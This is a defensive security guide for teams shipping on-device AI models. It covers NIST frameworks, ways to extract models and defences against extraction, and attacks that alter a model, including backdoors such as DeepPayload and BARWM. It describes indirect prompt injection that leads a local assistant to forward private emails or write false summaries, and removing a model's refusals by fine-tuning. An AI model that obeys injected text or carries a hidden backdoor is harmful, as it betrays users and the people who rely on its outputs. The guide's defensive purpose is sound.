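The AI RMF is more about people than technology. Its "govern" function calls for clear roles and for senior managers to take responsibility for decisions about risk. Suppose data scientists build the skin-cancer model, the mobile team puts it in the app and a cloud team runs the download server. If the model misses a type of melanoma, each team may expect another to withdraw it. The AI RMF gives the operator a reason to name in advance one person who can withdraw the model.

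The Cyber AI Profile and the overlays both help with choosing controls, but at different levels of detail. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) follows the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, which describe results, such as protecting stored data (PR.DS-01), and leave the method open. The matching control in SP 800-53 is SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest, and an overlay explains how to apply it to a particular kind of AI system. The letters in a control's number stand for its family, and a number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to the basic control.

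SP 800-218A covers the work before release. It tells developers to protect weights and configuration settings from unauthorised access and changes, which they can do on their own build servers. NIST left the deployment and operation of AI systems out of the document's scope, so a team that follows it completely may still ship an unprotected model file.

SP 800-163 describes how an organisation receives an app, tests it and approves or rejects it. A hospital might use this process before it puts the skin-cancer app on doctors' phones. NIST revised the document in 2019, before language models ran on phones, so the hospital should add its own questions about models. The most important is whether the app can download a new model after approval. If it can, the approval covers the program code but not necessarily the model the doctors will use.

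### Classifying three attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives five criteria that a team can use to classify an attack: the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It divides systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as language models.

NIST also distinguishes three main attacker goals. An availability attack keeps people from using the system, an integrity attack makes it produce output that suits the attacker, and a privacy attack extracts restricted information. "Privacy" here also covers the secrecy of the model's weights. For generative systems, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which someone gets around the limits set by the system's owner.

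| | Copied model file | Altered photograph given to a classifier | Hostile text in a document read by a local assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Predictive or generative | Predictive | Generative |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Privacy | Integrity | Integrity, privacy or availability |
| Capability | Reading the file, which isn't on NIST's list | Control of the input | Control of something the model reads |
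| Knowledge | None at first; structure and weights afterwards | Structure and weights | None needed |
| NIST number | NISTAML.03, Privacy Compromises | NISTAML.022, Evasion | NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection |

Copying the model file out of an app is the hardest attack to classify. The nearest entry seems to be Model Extraction (NISTAML.031), but Vassilev and colleagues define this as learning about a model by sending it queries, and someone who unpacks an app sends none. According to research they cite, queries also can't recover an exact copy of a model, only one that performs similarly.

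Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that runs a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. The team should therefore record the general privacy identifier, NISTAML.03, and take the attack method from ATT&CK. On a phone, for example, the method could be T1409 (Stored Application Data).

NIST is building its overlays by matching attack numbers to SP 800-53 controls, so a wrong number can lead to the wrong controls. The outline links NISTAML.031 to monitoring for denial of service (SC-05(03)), preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)) and monitoring the system in real time (SI-04(02)). These controls make sense when the operator runs the model, but none of them stops someone from copying a file out of an app package on their own computer.

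The altered photograph fits the taxonomy much better. Evasion covers any input that someone has changed to get a wrong answer, whether they used gradients or a disguise. Vassilev and colleagues describe a fraud case in which a man wore wigs to get past a face-recognition service. Black-box evasion has its own number, NISTAML.025, so the team can use NISTAML.022 when the attacker has the weights. The outline links NISTAML.022 to threat modelling, quality metrics, the reuse of information about known threats, and impact analysis of changes. The operator can do all of this before each release, so these controls still apply to a model inside an app.

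An attack that uses hostile text needs a NIST identifier for its method and sometimes another for its result. If a document tells a local assistant to forward private emails, the result is Compromising Connected Resources (NISTAML.039). If it makes the assistant write a false summary, the result is Misaligned Outputs (NISTAML.027). If it sets the assistant a long, pointless task, the result is an availability attack (NISTAML.017). Recording the results separately helps in choosing controls, because a limit on running time stops the pointless task but not the forwarding of emails.

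The attacker's identity also matters. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the victim is often the user. Hostile instructions typed by the user are a direct prompting attack (NISTAML.018). Vassilev and colleagues use the term fine-tuning circumvention for a third case, in which a phone's owner edits a local model's weights to remove its refusals. An input filter may help against the first two attacks, but it does not help against the third.

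DeepPayload, which adds a backdoor to a finished model, has no exact match in NIST's taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors built into a model's structure require access to the model's design or training environment. Li and colleagues needed neither, because they altered models taken from apps. The closest match is Model Poisoning (NISTAML.026), which covers direct changes to a trained model. A team shouldn't dismiss this attack just because its own training servers are secure.

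NIST has recorded an error on page x of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. That page is part of the index of attack numbers, so the team should check each number against the section that describes the attack. The matching of attacks to controls is also incomplete. One of the controls written out in the outline concerns denial of service, but none of them lists the energy-latency attack (NISTAML.014), which makes a predictive model waste power or time.

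### Why the team should assume that attackers have the weights

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use the interface that everyone already has. This is true of a hosted model, but when a model is bundled with an app, every user also has the model file, so a white-box attack may require no more access than a black-box one.

Encryption or a TEE can make the weights harder to get, but the operator needs that protection to hold against every user. Suppose that an app has a million users and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting the model and putting it online. If the users act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

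1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000,

or more than 99.99%. After that, every other attacker can download the weights, and the operator can't take them back.

NIST uses "white-box" in two senses. The general definition given by Vassilev and colleagues includes knowledge of the training data and training settings, which a model file usually doesn't contain, so someone who has unpacked an app is a gray-box attacker by that definition. In their discussion of evasion, however, white-box means knowing the model's structure and weights, which is also how app security researchers generally use the term. The simplest solution is to write "has the structure and weights, but not the training data" in the register.

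The team can reasonably record that an attacker has less than white-box knowledge in some cases. An app that uses the operating system's model, or a program that connects to someone else's local model server, can often only query the model. If the operator adds a secret adapter to a public model, the attacker starts with most of the weights but not all of them. The team should include its evidence, such as a test in which people with a rooted phone failed to extract the weights, and the date, because a new extraction method could make the result worthless.

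White-box access changes the meaning of a supplier's claim that its model is "robust". Let f be the model, xᵢ a test picture and yᵢ its correct label. The model's robust accuracy is the share of n test pictures for which

f(xᵢ + d) = yᵢ for every allowed change d.

The allowed changes might be all those that alter each colour value by at most a set amount. Testers can't try every one, so they run an attack and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss some harmful changes, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A stronger attack can only lower this limit.

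Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered pictures right. A black-box attack limited to 500 queries per picture fools it on 90 of them, so the supplier reports a robust accuracy of 81%. Then someone with the weights uses gradients to fool it on 540 of the 900. That leaves 360 correct, so the true robust accuracy can't be higher than 36%. The supplier's 81% was correct for the attack it used, but it mostly measured how hard it is to find a harmful change in 500 queries, a limit that doesn't apply to an attacker with the model file.

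Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that got past 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to beat it. Developers should test a defence built into an app the same way, because anyone who unpacks the app can study the defence.

Before relying on a robustness claim, the operator should ask the supplier:

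- Did the testers have the weights?
- Did they know about the defence and adapt their attack to it?
- Which changes to the input did they allow?
- Did they test the quantised file that users will receive, or the original model?

Some claims don't depend on keeping the weights secret. Differential privacy, for example, is a way of training a model so that any one person's data has only a limited effect on the result. In its basic form, for any two sets of training data D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible trained models,

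P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S).

The guarantee applies to the trained model itself, so it holds even if the attacker can read every weight. It limits how well someone can tell whether a particular patient's photographs were in the training data, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

The guarantee that differential privacy gives depends heavily on the size of ε. When ε is 1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, for which the factor is about 330 million. The actual leak may be much smaller than this worst case, so they recommend also measuring it with simulated attacks. Testers of an on-device model should have the weights when running these attacks. A claim that a model uses differential privacy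 is of little use without the value of ε and the measured leak.

### Company-managed devices, consumers' devices and servers

The outline describes using predictive AI to forecast when machines will need repairs and to screen job applicants. In both cases, the model runs on the organisation's premises or with a cloud provider. NIST hasn't yet written an example in which the model runs on a user's device, so an app team has to work out where each control can operate.

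A company-managed device is a device that an employer has enrolled in a management system, which lets administrators set rules for it remotely. The operator may be that employer, or a vendor that sells the app to the employer and must ask the employer for the right settings. In the table, a control counts as enforceable if it still works when the person holding the device tries to defeat it.

| Control family | Enforceable on a company-managed device | Enforceable on a consumer's device | Enforceable on the operator's servers |
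|---|---|---|---|
| Access (AC) | Mostly: the employer can withhold administrator rights and block unapproved apps | Only against other people and apps | Yes: the operator decides who gets models, keys and refunds |
| Integrity (SI) | Mostly: the employer can keep out altered apps and cut off devices that fail checks | No: the owner can remove the app's checks | Yes: the operator can refuse results without valid attestation |
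| Audit (AU) | Mostly: the employer can collect logs | No: the owner can block or falsify them | Yes, for downloads, key requests and anything else that reaches the server |
| Configuration (CM) | Mostly: the employer can set the app version and delay system updates | Partly: a server can turn away old versions | Yes: the operator controls the list of approved models |
| Incident response (IR) | Mostly: the employer can remove the app, erase the device or examine it | Partly: the operator can warn users and cut off online features | Yes: the operator can revoke credentials and stop downloads |
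| Supply chain (SR) | Yes, at installation: the employer can vet the app and distribute it privately | No: the owner can install a copy from anywhere | Yes: the operator can check and sign each model before release |

The table's entry for managed devices is only "Mostly" because the employee has physical possession of the device. Someone who roots a phone may be able to make the management software report that nothing has changed, although attestation makes this harder. Management also covers less on an employee's own phone, where the employer may control only a separate work area. If the operator sells the same app to the public, strict rules on company phones don't keep its model secret.

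Access controls are useful even where the owner can remove them. NIST applies least privilege (AC-06) to services and AI agents as well as people, so each should have only the rights its task requires. In a consumer app, narrow tools limit the assistant's rights in this way, and they still restrict what a stranger can do by sending a hostile document.

Integrity checks have the same limits. The outline proposes SI-07, which covers software and information integrity, and its enhancement SI-07(05), which covers automatic responses to failed checks. On a consumer's phone, that response might be to download a fresh copy of a damaged model, but for an "over 18" verdict, the response has to come from the server.

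For SI-04(02), NIST describes tools that track all activity involving a deployed model. An employer could come close to this on its own devices, but it would then collect everything employees typed into a local assistant, including things they would never put in a work email. Logging tool calls with the model's version and hash is usually enough. On consumers' devices, logs are mainly useful for finding faults.

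Configuration changes are easier to control on managed devices. NIST warns in the outline that small configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and calls for analysing their impact (CM-04). For an app, such changes include a new quantisation setting, an updated runtime or a new version of the operating system's model. An employer can usually delay a system update for a limited time while the operator tests the app. Consumers update whenever they like, so the operator has to test beta versions of the operating system and be ready to switch off a feature that stops working properly.

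The outline doesn't list any incident-response controls, possibly because NIST assumes the organisation already has SP 800-53's moderate baseline, a standard set of controls that includes incident handling. An incident-response plan for an app still has to separate what the operator can do within an hour, such as switching off an online feature, from what may take weeks, such as getting most users to update. It should also state that the operator can't recover saved copies.

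Supply-chain controls depend least on the device because the operator does most of the work before release. The outline proposes controls on provenance (SR-04) and component authenticity (SR-11). For a model, this means recording where the weights came from, who converted them and which file went into which version of the app. The records stay on the operator's servers, so they are equally reliable for managed and consumer devices. The operator can later use them to tell whether a suspicious model file is one it shipped.

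### Whether these documents are too general for an app team

An app developer could fairly object that little of this gives practical instructions. None of these documents explains how to look for a .tflite file in an Android package, for example. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives power grids that balance loads and customer service organisations as examples of what the Cyber AI Profile's section on securing AI covers. The outline's two examples have just as little in common with a photo app. The moderate baseline contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements, and a company with four developers is unlikely to have put them all in place. NIST has asked for other ways to handle the assumption that these controls are already in place, which suggests that it recognises the problem.

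The objection is right about technical detail, for which a mobile team needs MASVS and AISVS. A small team that worked through SP 800-53 first would spend weeks on controls for buildings and power supplies while the model in its published app remained unencrypted.

OWASP's tests can reveal a weakness, but they don't determine what the operator should do about it. If a tester reports that anyone can extract the model, the mobile team and the data scientists may each expect the other to encrypt it. A manager may decide that the model isn't worth protecting but never write this down, so a year later nobody knows whether the company accepted the risk or forgot about it. NIST's documents help because they require the operator to state who owns each risk, what evidence shows that a control works, and who has accepted the remaining risk.

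NIST's documents leave the decision to the operator. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept because that depends on the application. The overlays are optional, and NIST describes them as a starting point to use alongside an organisation's own risk programme. The operator can use only the parts that are useful.

The most useful part for a small team may be the form that NIST proposes for each control. The outline names SI-07 but doesn't yet include a completed form for it. The team behind the age-check app could write its own and add three lines for ownership, evidence and acceptance:

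| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | SI-07, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Life-cycle phase | Deployment and maintenance |
| Assumption | The owner controls the phone, so a check inside the app isn't enough |
| Adaptation | The server accepts a verdict only with valid attestation from an unaltered app |
| Attack | NISTAML.026, Model Poisoning |
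| Owner (added) | Head of mobile development |
| Evidence (added) | A tester replaced the model in version 4.2, and the server rejected the verdict |
| Risk accepted (added) | Someone may still hold up another person's photograph; the head of product accepted this for six months |

This form takes perhaps half an hour to fill in, and most apps need it for only a few controls. The last line is the hardest to write because a named manager must accept a known weakness. In a very small company, the same person may own the control, test it and accept the risk. The form is still a useful record, but someone outside the company should repeat the test if a failure could seriously harm users.

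## Keeping the model from being copied

An attacker can copy an on-device model from the app package, the device's memory or traces left by its computation, or by imitating its answers. A defence against one route may do nothing against the others, so the operator should know which routes an attacker could use before paying for protection.

### Four ways to copy a model

*SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sorts published attacks into these four groups. The easiest attack is to download the app, unpack it with a tool such as apktool and look for files in known model formats. A script can do this to thousands of apps without running any of them. Finding the model file gives the attacker what ATLAS calls Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044), but the attacker still has to work out what the input should look like and what each output number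 means. That is easy for a common task in a common format, and harder for a model built for one unusual job.

If the operator has encrypted the model file, the attacker can wait for the app to decrypt it. Methods for computing on encrypted weights exist, but Nayan and colleagues call them far from practical, so an ordinary app has the plain weights in memory whenever it uses its model. The attacker runs the app on a rooted phone and uses a tool such as Frida to insert code that searches the running app's memory for the model. TFLite files are easier to find because they contain a short version marker, such as "TFL3". ModelXtractor, a tool that Sun and colleagues published in 2021, recovered models protected by three layers of encryption. This method doesn't suit mass copying, because the attacker has to make each app load its model first.

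Side channels, such as timing and power use, reveal a model's structure more often than its weights. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack on a mobile graphics chip that identified structures from the timing of each operation with 97.2% accuracy, even when the operations' names were disguised. Knowing the structure alone helps an attacker little if the app uses a well-known design such as MobileNet.

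These attacks are also hard to repeat outside the laboratory. Nayan and colleagues reproduced DeepSniffer's published results, but the attack failed on models from real apps. They doubt that such attacks are practical because the attacker usually has to run a program alongside the victim's or share memory with it. That is hard for a stranger but much easier for the device's owner.

An attacker can imitate a model by sending it many inputs and training a new model on its answers. Nayan and colleagues reproduced an attack of this kind in the laboratory with 92% to 94% accuracy. They found only eight models from real apps in the format the attack code needed, and the code couldn't load any of them.

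An attacker who has the file doesn't need to imitate the model. Imitation matters again when the operator blocks other ways of copying the model, for example by running it on a server or in a TEE, because it still has to answer its users. Nayan and colleagues suggest that 10,000 queries would use enough power for a defender to notice. That might expose malware on someone else's phone, but it wouldn't deter an attacker who runs the queries on their own.

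### How many models are readable

The earliest survey that Nayan and colleagues discuss, from 2019, examined 16,500 Google Play apps and extracted 211 models. Of these models, 39.2% were obfuscated and 19.2% were encrypted. In 2021, Sun and colleagues found that between 34% and 76% of the models in apps from three stores had no protection, depending on the store. They also found the same model in more than 80 apps.

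Nayan and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale. They collected about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards and used Sun and colleagues' search tool, ModelXray, to find about 16,500 models. Many apps contained identical files, so only about 3,000 of the models were unique. The tool extracted 48.81% of all the models in readable form, but only 33.83% of the unique ones. The readable share rose over the four years.

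The gap between the two percentages suggests that apps share readable models more often than protected ones. The figures imply about 8,050 copies of 1,015 readable models, or about eight copies each, compared with about four copies of each protected model. Many of the widely shared models may be public ones that nobody meant to keep secret. The survey counts readable files, so it doesn't measure how many companies have lost something valuable.

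Copying models from memory was much less successful. Nayan and colleagues found 27 encrypted models in formats that ModelXtractor supports and tried to extract 10 of them, chosen at random, but recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps resisted Frida or never started their model. Others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country.

Ten failed attacks don't prove that encryption works, because an attack that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Requiring a bank account isn't a security control either, because the bank's own customers have one. The test does show that ready-made tools may not be enough and that an attacker may have to spend time on each app.

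A copied model is more useful to an attacker who can run it outside the app. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a 2024 study, DeMistify, that covered 1,511 mobile apps and reported a reuse rate of 82.73%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 33.83%, which comes from a study of whether attackers could read models, not reuse them. The large surveys that looked for readable files used Android packages, so their results may not apply to iPhone or desktop apps.

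### What each defence leaves exposed

Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that about half of the defence papers they reviewed concern theft and none concern adversarial attacks, but these shares are based on small numbers. They count 71 works in their introduction, while their selection table ends with 61, of which 17 are on attacks and 44 on defences. Roughly 22 defence papers therefore concern theft. Of the attack papers, four concern theft and six concern adversarial attacks.

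The table lists the defences roughly from the least to the most work for an app team. Watermarking comes last because it doesn't prevent copying.

| Defence | Copying from the package | Copying from memory on a rooted device | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable part on a server | Stops it for that part | Stops it for that part | The server can limit queries |
| Encryption with a key held in hardware | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
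| Obfuscated model file | Slows it | Slows it | Doesn't stop it |
| Key released after attestation | Stops it | Stops it only if the check detects the rooting | Doesn't stop it |
| Whole model in a TEE | Stops it | Stops it unless the TEE fails | Doesn't stop it |
| Part in a TEE, the rest disguised | Stops direct copying | Researchers have rebuilt such models | Doesn't stop it |
| Watermark | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

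### Keeping the valuable part on a server

Keeping a model's weights on a server is the only sure way to stop a device's owner from copying them from the device. ATLAS recommends considering this under AML.M0017, and the operator may need to move only part of the model to the server. For example, a skin-cancer app could use a public image model on the phone to turn a photograph into 1,280 numbers, then send these to a small private classifier on the server. At 16 bits each, the numbers take up 2,560 bytes, far less than the photograph.

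The user gives up some privacy, because an attacker may be able to learn about the picture from those numbers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list the leakage of such intermediate results as a separate threat. The app also needs a connection, and the operator has to pay for a server.

Splitting a language model is harder. Suppose the operator keeps an adapter on the server that changes the output of each of the model's 28 layers. If the phone has to contact the server at every layer and each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, each token (a word or part of a word) requires 1.4 seconds of waiting. A better split might leave the model on the phone and keep a private database or a final decision on the server.

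### Encrypting the file and protecting the key

Encryption stops someone from reading the model directly from the app package. Nayan and colleagues consider even traditional encryption highly effective against large-scale copying, and both Apple's Core ML and Samsung's Knox support it. The benefit disappears if the operator puts the key in the same package, a mistake earlier researchers found in real apps.

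Secure hardware, such as Apple's Secure Enclave or the hardware behind the Android Keystore, can hold a key without exposing it to the app. Every device has a different hardware key, but all users usually get the same encrypted model. The operator therefore encrypts the model once with a model key, then encrypts a separate copy of the model key for each device. The device's hardware decrypts its copy, and the app uses the model key to decrypt the model.

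Storing the key in hardware doesn't stop someone from copying the model from memory while it runs, so the operator should record this control only as protection for information at rest (SC-28).

The delay depends on the model's size and on the software. Nayan and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds to decrypt a 1-megabyte file on a Pixel 6 phone. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.9 seconds for 8 gigabytes on a development board. Encryption also uses little energy. It added less than 3 joules in a test on an Intel processor, and a 19-watt-hour phone battery stores 68,400 joules.

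Memory can be a bigger problem, because an app that loads the whole encrypted file before decrypting it briefly holds two copies, which could take 2 gigabytes for a 1-gigabyte model. Decrypting the file in small pieces avoids this. Some runtimes accept only a file path, so a developer may save the decrypted model in a temporary folder, where an attacker can copy it. A tester should therefore search the app's storage while the model is running.

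### Obfuscating the model

Nayan and colleagues describe several tools that obfuscate the model itself, not just the app's code. MACE turns a model into C++ code, while NCNN stores it in a binary format without the text that would help someone read it. MMGuard adds an extra input for a secret token, and the model gives wrong answers without the token.

These methods can defeat a script that searches for familiar file types, or a memory tool that looks for "TFL3". But the device still has to use the weights, so a patient attacker can study the code that reads the disguised model and watch the app supply the secret token.

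The burden of obfuscation is mostly extra development work. Many of these tools work with only one family of models or one company's products, and the team has to check that the converted model still gives the same answers. The team may have to repeat this work when the runtime is updated. For these reasons, obfuscation makes more sense as an addition to encryption than as a replacement for it.

### Releasing the key only after attestation

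If the package contains an encrypted model but no key, the operator can decide which devices get to open it. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The app creates a pair of keys in the device's secure hardware. The private key stays there.
2. The server sends a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The device returns signed evidence about the app, the state of the operating system and the public key, together with the random number.
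4. The server checks the signature and the random number, and confirms that the app is unaltered and the device meets its rules.
5. The server encrypts the model key with the device's public key and sends it back.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing old evidence. The signed evidence must include the public key, because otherwise an attacker could pass the check on a healthy phone and have the server encrypt the model key for a different device.

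This stops people who download the package but never run the genuine app, as well as many altered apps and rooted phones. The server can also refuse keys for a withdrawn model or detect that one account has requested keys for 500 devices. It can't detect what happens after the fifth step, when the decrypted weights are in ordinary memory. An attacker who roots the device later, or who has hidden the rooting from the check, can copy them from there.

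The user needs a connection the first time, and again whenever the key expires if the operator uses renewable leases. The load on the server is small, because 200,000 devices that renew every 14 days make only about one request every six seconds. The bigger problem is that strict rules lock out some honest users, such as those with an unusual version of Android. The operator should decide in advance what to give these users instead, perhaps a weaker public model.

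Attestation is more useful when the code that will hold the decrypted model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the attestation covers that code. The server can then verify that it is sending the key to an isolated program rather than to an app in ordinary memory.

### Running the whole model in a TEE

Most phones have Arm TrustZone, which divides the system into a secure part and a normal part that runs the operating system and apps. Phone makers designed the secure part for small jobs such as managing keys. A language model needs gigabytes of memory and often the AI chip, which the secure part normally can't use.

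Wang and colleagues measured the delay from simply moving a model into secure memory. They used Llama-3-8B, which takes up about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, and a 512-token prompt. Preparing the secure memory and loading the model took 11.6 seconds, and processing the prompt on the CPU then took another 164 seconds.

TZ-LLM decrypts later parts of the model while earlier parts are running, and lets the secure part of the phone temporarily use the AI chip. The phone stores the model key encrypted. Only the secure operating system can decrypt the key, and only the program that runs the model may use it. An attacker who compromised Android would find only encrypted weights in storage and couldn't read the secure memory.

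TrustZone can protect only a few regions of memory, each a continuous block, so a busy device must first move other data out of the way. Finding 8 gigabytes this way took 6.44 seconds on the development board used to test *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *FlexServe* cut this to 0.57 seconds by blocking the normal system's access one small page at a time. The normal system can still request the pages back when other apps need them.

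| System | Compared with | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | The same model without protection, loaded from storage | 5.2–28.3% slower | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| FlexServe | A simple TrustZone design that uses only the main processor | 10.05 times faster on average | 24.14% faster on average |
| FlexServe | A TrustZone design with overlapped loading and the AI chip | 2.44 times faster on average | About the same |
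| FlexServe | The same kind of system without protection | No average given | 3.01% slower on average |

FlexServe's "10 times faster" is relative to a slow secure design, not an unprotected model. TZ-LLM's small overhead also depends on the comparison. When the unprotected model was already in memory, Wang and colleagues reported an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for the first token in short chats, but only 8.1% to 21.2% on two other sets of tasks. Keeping part of the model in secure memory between requests reduces the delay but leaves less memory for other apps.

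Memory is the harder limit on a phone. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 with 16 gigabytes was using 8.83 gigabytes right after startup, which leaves too little for an 8-gigabyte model unless the system clears cached data. A simpler design that kept 8 gigabytes permanently in the secure part slowed a database on the development board by about 43%. With FlexServe, the other programs they tested kept 97.2% of their normal performance.

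Neither system protects against side-channel or physical attacks. TZ-LLM exposes the size of each block of weights and how long each job takes on the AI chip, which may reveal the model's structure. TrustZone doesn't encrypt its memory, so someone with the right equipment may be able to read the memory chips.

For most app operators, the bigger obstacle is getting permission. FlexServe runs as a secure program that the device's maker has to sign, so an independent developer can't add it to every customer's phone through an app update. Running the whole model in TrustZone is therefore realistic for phone makers, their partners and companies that build their own devices, but seldom for a small app company.

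### Running only part of it in a TEE

Many designs save secure memory and time by running the heavy calculations on the ordinary graphics or AI chip. The TEE disguises a layer's weights W as W′ before sending them to the chip. For an input X, the chip returns X × W′, from which the TEE computes X × W. This correction must take much less computation than the original multiplication, or there is little point in using the chip.

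Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a study from September 2026, show that several published disguises come down to four simple changes. Any affordable combination of the four has the form

W′ = (W + S + L) × D × Π,

where S changes a small share of the weights, L adds a regular pattern that is cheap to subtract, D multiplies each column by its own number and Π shuffles the columns.

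The weakness is that each column largely keeps its direction. Suppose a layer has two columns, (3, 4) and (4, −3). The TEE multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the attacker sees (20, −15) and (6, 8). But 6 and 8 are still in the ratio 3 to 4. If the operator fine-tuned a public model, the public model's columns might be (3.1, 3.9) and (4.1, −2.9). The attacker can match each disguised column to the public column that points in nearly the same direction.

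Zhou and colleagues built an attack called Collapse on this idea. It compares several disguised versions of the same weights to line up their columns and remove L, then matches them to the public model. Finally, it corrects the remaining errors by training the rebuilt model on labelled examples, no more than 1% of the original training data.

The attack was tested on four models with up to 1.54 billion weights. Against six kinds of disguise, the rebuilt models averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy. An attacker with full access to the weights reached 91.11%, and one with only the public model and the same few examples reached 62.51%. The disguises therefore gave almost no protection against this attack.

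Frequent key changes, which an operator might schedule as a precaution, can help an attacker who records everything the chip receives. Each new key gives the attacker another disguised version of the model to compare with the earlier ones.

The tests covered only classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and the main results come from one run per setting. The attack also needs a public starting model, so it may not work against an operator that trained its model from scratch. But most small companies fine-tune a public model because training their own is too expensive.

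Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows together. It lowered the rebuilt models' average accuracy to 62.23%, about the same as when the attacker doesn't have the disguised weights. They tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to the new disguise, and they don't claim it is secure in general. An operator shouldn't rely on it until other researchers have tried to break it.

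The new disguise can also make a model very slow. In the prototype, one disguised block of BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, took about 903 milliseconds. The graphics chip spent less than 5 milliseconds of that on calculations, and moving data and correcting results took most of the rest. BERT-Base has 12 such blocks, so a complete pass would take nearly 11 seconds at that rate. The prototype was written in Python, and a version written for speed would probably be faster.

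### Watermarking the model

One common way to watermark a model is to train it to give chosen, unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. If the owner later suspects that a competitor's app contains the model, they can test the app with those inputs.

Suppose a classifier has 10 possible answers and the owner uses 20 secret pictures. If an unrelated model has a 10% chance of giving the chosen answer to each picture, the chance that it matches at least 10 of them is about 7 in a million. The owner could therefore still make a strong case even if the thief had erased half of the marks.

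The watermark adds no delay when the app runs, although it takes extra training and may slightly reduce accuracy. A thief can try to remove it by retraining the model. If every customer gets the same watermark, it can't show who leaked the file. The team should record the secret inputs securely, because they work much like a backdoor's trigger and a later security test may otherwise report them as an attack.

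Watermarking is worth the effort only if the operator can realistically find copies and would act on the evidence. It does little against someone who runs a stolen model privately.

### Deciding whether secrecy is worth paying for

The operator can work through these questions in order:

1. **Can anyone already get the same weights?** If so, spend nothing on keeping them secret. The app still has to protect its copy from changes.
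2. **Would one public copy cause serious harm?** If so, keep the valuable part on a server, because no defence on a customer's device can guarantee that nobody will copy it.
3. **Does the model have to run locally, and would a leak be costly but bearable?** Encrypt it, keep the key in hardware and release it only after attestation. Add obfuscation if automated copying is a particular concern.
4. **Does the operator control the device or have an agreement with its maker?** If so, consider running the whole model in a TEE. Don't count on a disguise for the parts left outside.
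5. **Would the operator pursue someone who used a copy?** If so, add a watermark before release.

For a popular app, secrecy usually only delays copying. The delay is worth roughly the number of months gained multiplied by the monthly value of the model's exclusivity. Suppose exclusivity is worth $10,000 a month and the operator will replace the model after a year. A leak on the first day would cost $120,000. Encryption that delays the leak by eight months would save $80,000, which may easily justify a few weeks of work. If the operator releases a new model every month, encryption can't save more than $10,000 per model.

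Secrecy shouldn't be the only thing that protects a decision. If the age check is safe only while its model stays secret, a leak can lead to fraud, so the operator needs a different control on the decision.

An openly published model needs no entry for loss of secrecy, even though OWASP's lists include model theft. The team should instead write "not applicable: public weights" in the register and name the exact version, so a reviewer can confirm that the weights are public. Encrypting an unmodified copy of Gemma would slow the app's launch and complicate updates without hiding anything.

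A fine-tuned public model falls between the two cases. If the operator ships the adapter as a separate file, it can encrypt only that file, which may be a small fraction of the model's size. Merging the adapter into the public weights doesn't hide it, because anyone who can read the result can subtract the original:

adapter's changes = merged weights − public weights.

Quantisation makes the recovered adapter less exact, but the attacker doesn't need to separate it if the merged model already does what they want. The operator then has to protect the whole merged file or accept that others can copy its work.

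## Keeping the model and its runtime from being altered

Even an app that ships a public model has to protect it from tampering, which can happen at four points on the way from the publisher to the user's device.

| Where the change happens | Example | Usual victim | Entries for the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operator receives the model | A supplier's model contains a backdoor | Every user | M2, ML06 or LLM04:2026; AML.T0010.003; SR-04 |
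| In the build | Someone with access to the build server swaps the converted file | Every user | CM-04; SP 800-218A |
| In a download or update | An attacker on the network replaces the file | Users who download it | M5; T1638 or T1557; SI-07 |
| On the device | Malware or the owner edits the stored model | The user, or whoever relies on the result | M7, ML10; T1641 or T1565.001; SI-07 |

The first two points are the most dangerous because the operator then signs the altered model, and it passes every later check. They can also overlap. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that the supplier plants in a full-precision model and that stays inactive until the operator converts the weights to 8 bits. A team that tests only the original model but ships the quantised one would miss it.

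The team needs different on-device controls for strangers and device owners. It can try to stop a stranger from putting an altered model on other people's devices, but an owner who wants to cheat an age check already has the device the model runs on.

### Backdoors and malware hidden in the weights

DeepPayload adds an extra branch to a model, which anyone can see by opening the file in a model viewer. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes BARWM, a newer attack that leaves the model's structure unchanged. The attacker rebuilds an app's model in a trainable form, retrains it on a mixture of ordinary and marked pictures, and converts it back. A second network marks the pictures by hiding a short text in them as faint pixel changes. These changes differ from picture to picture, so a defender has no common pattern to look for.

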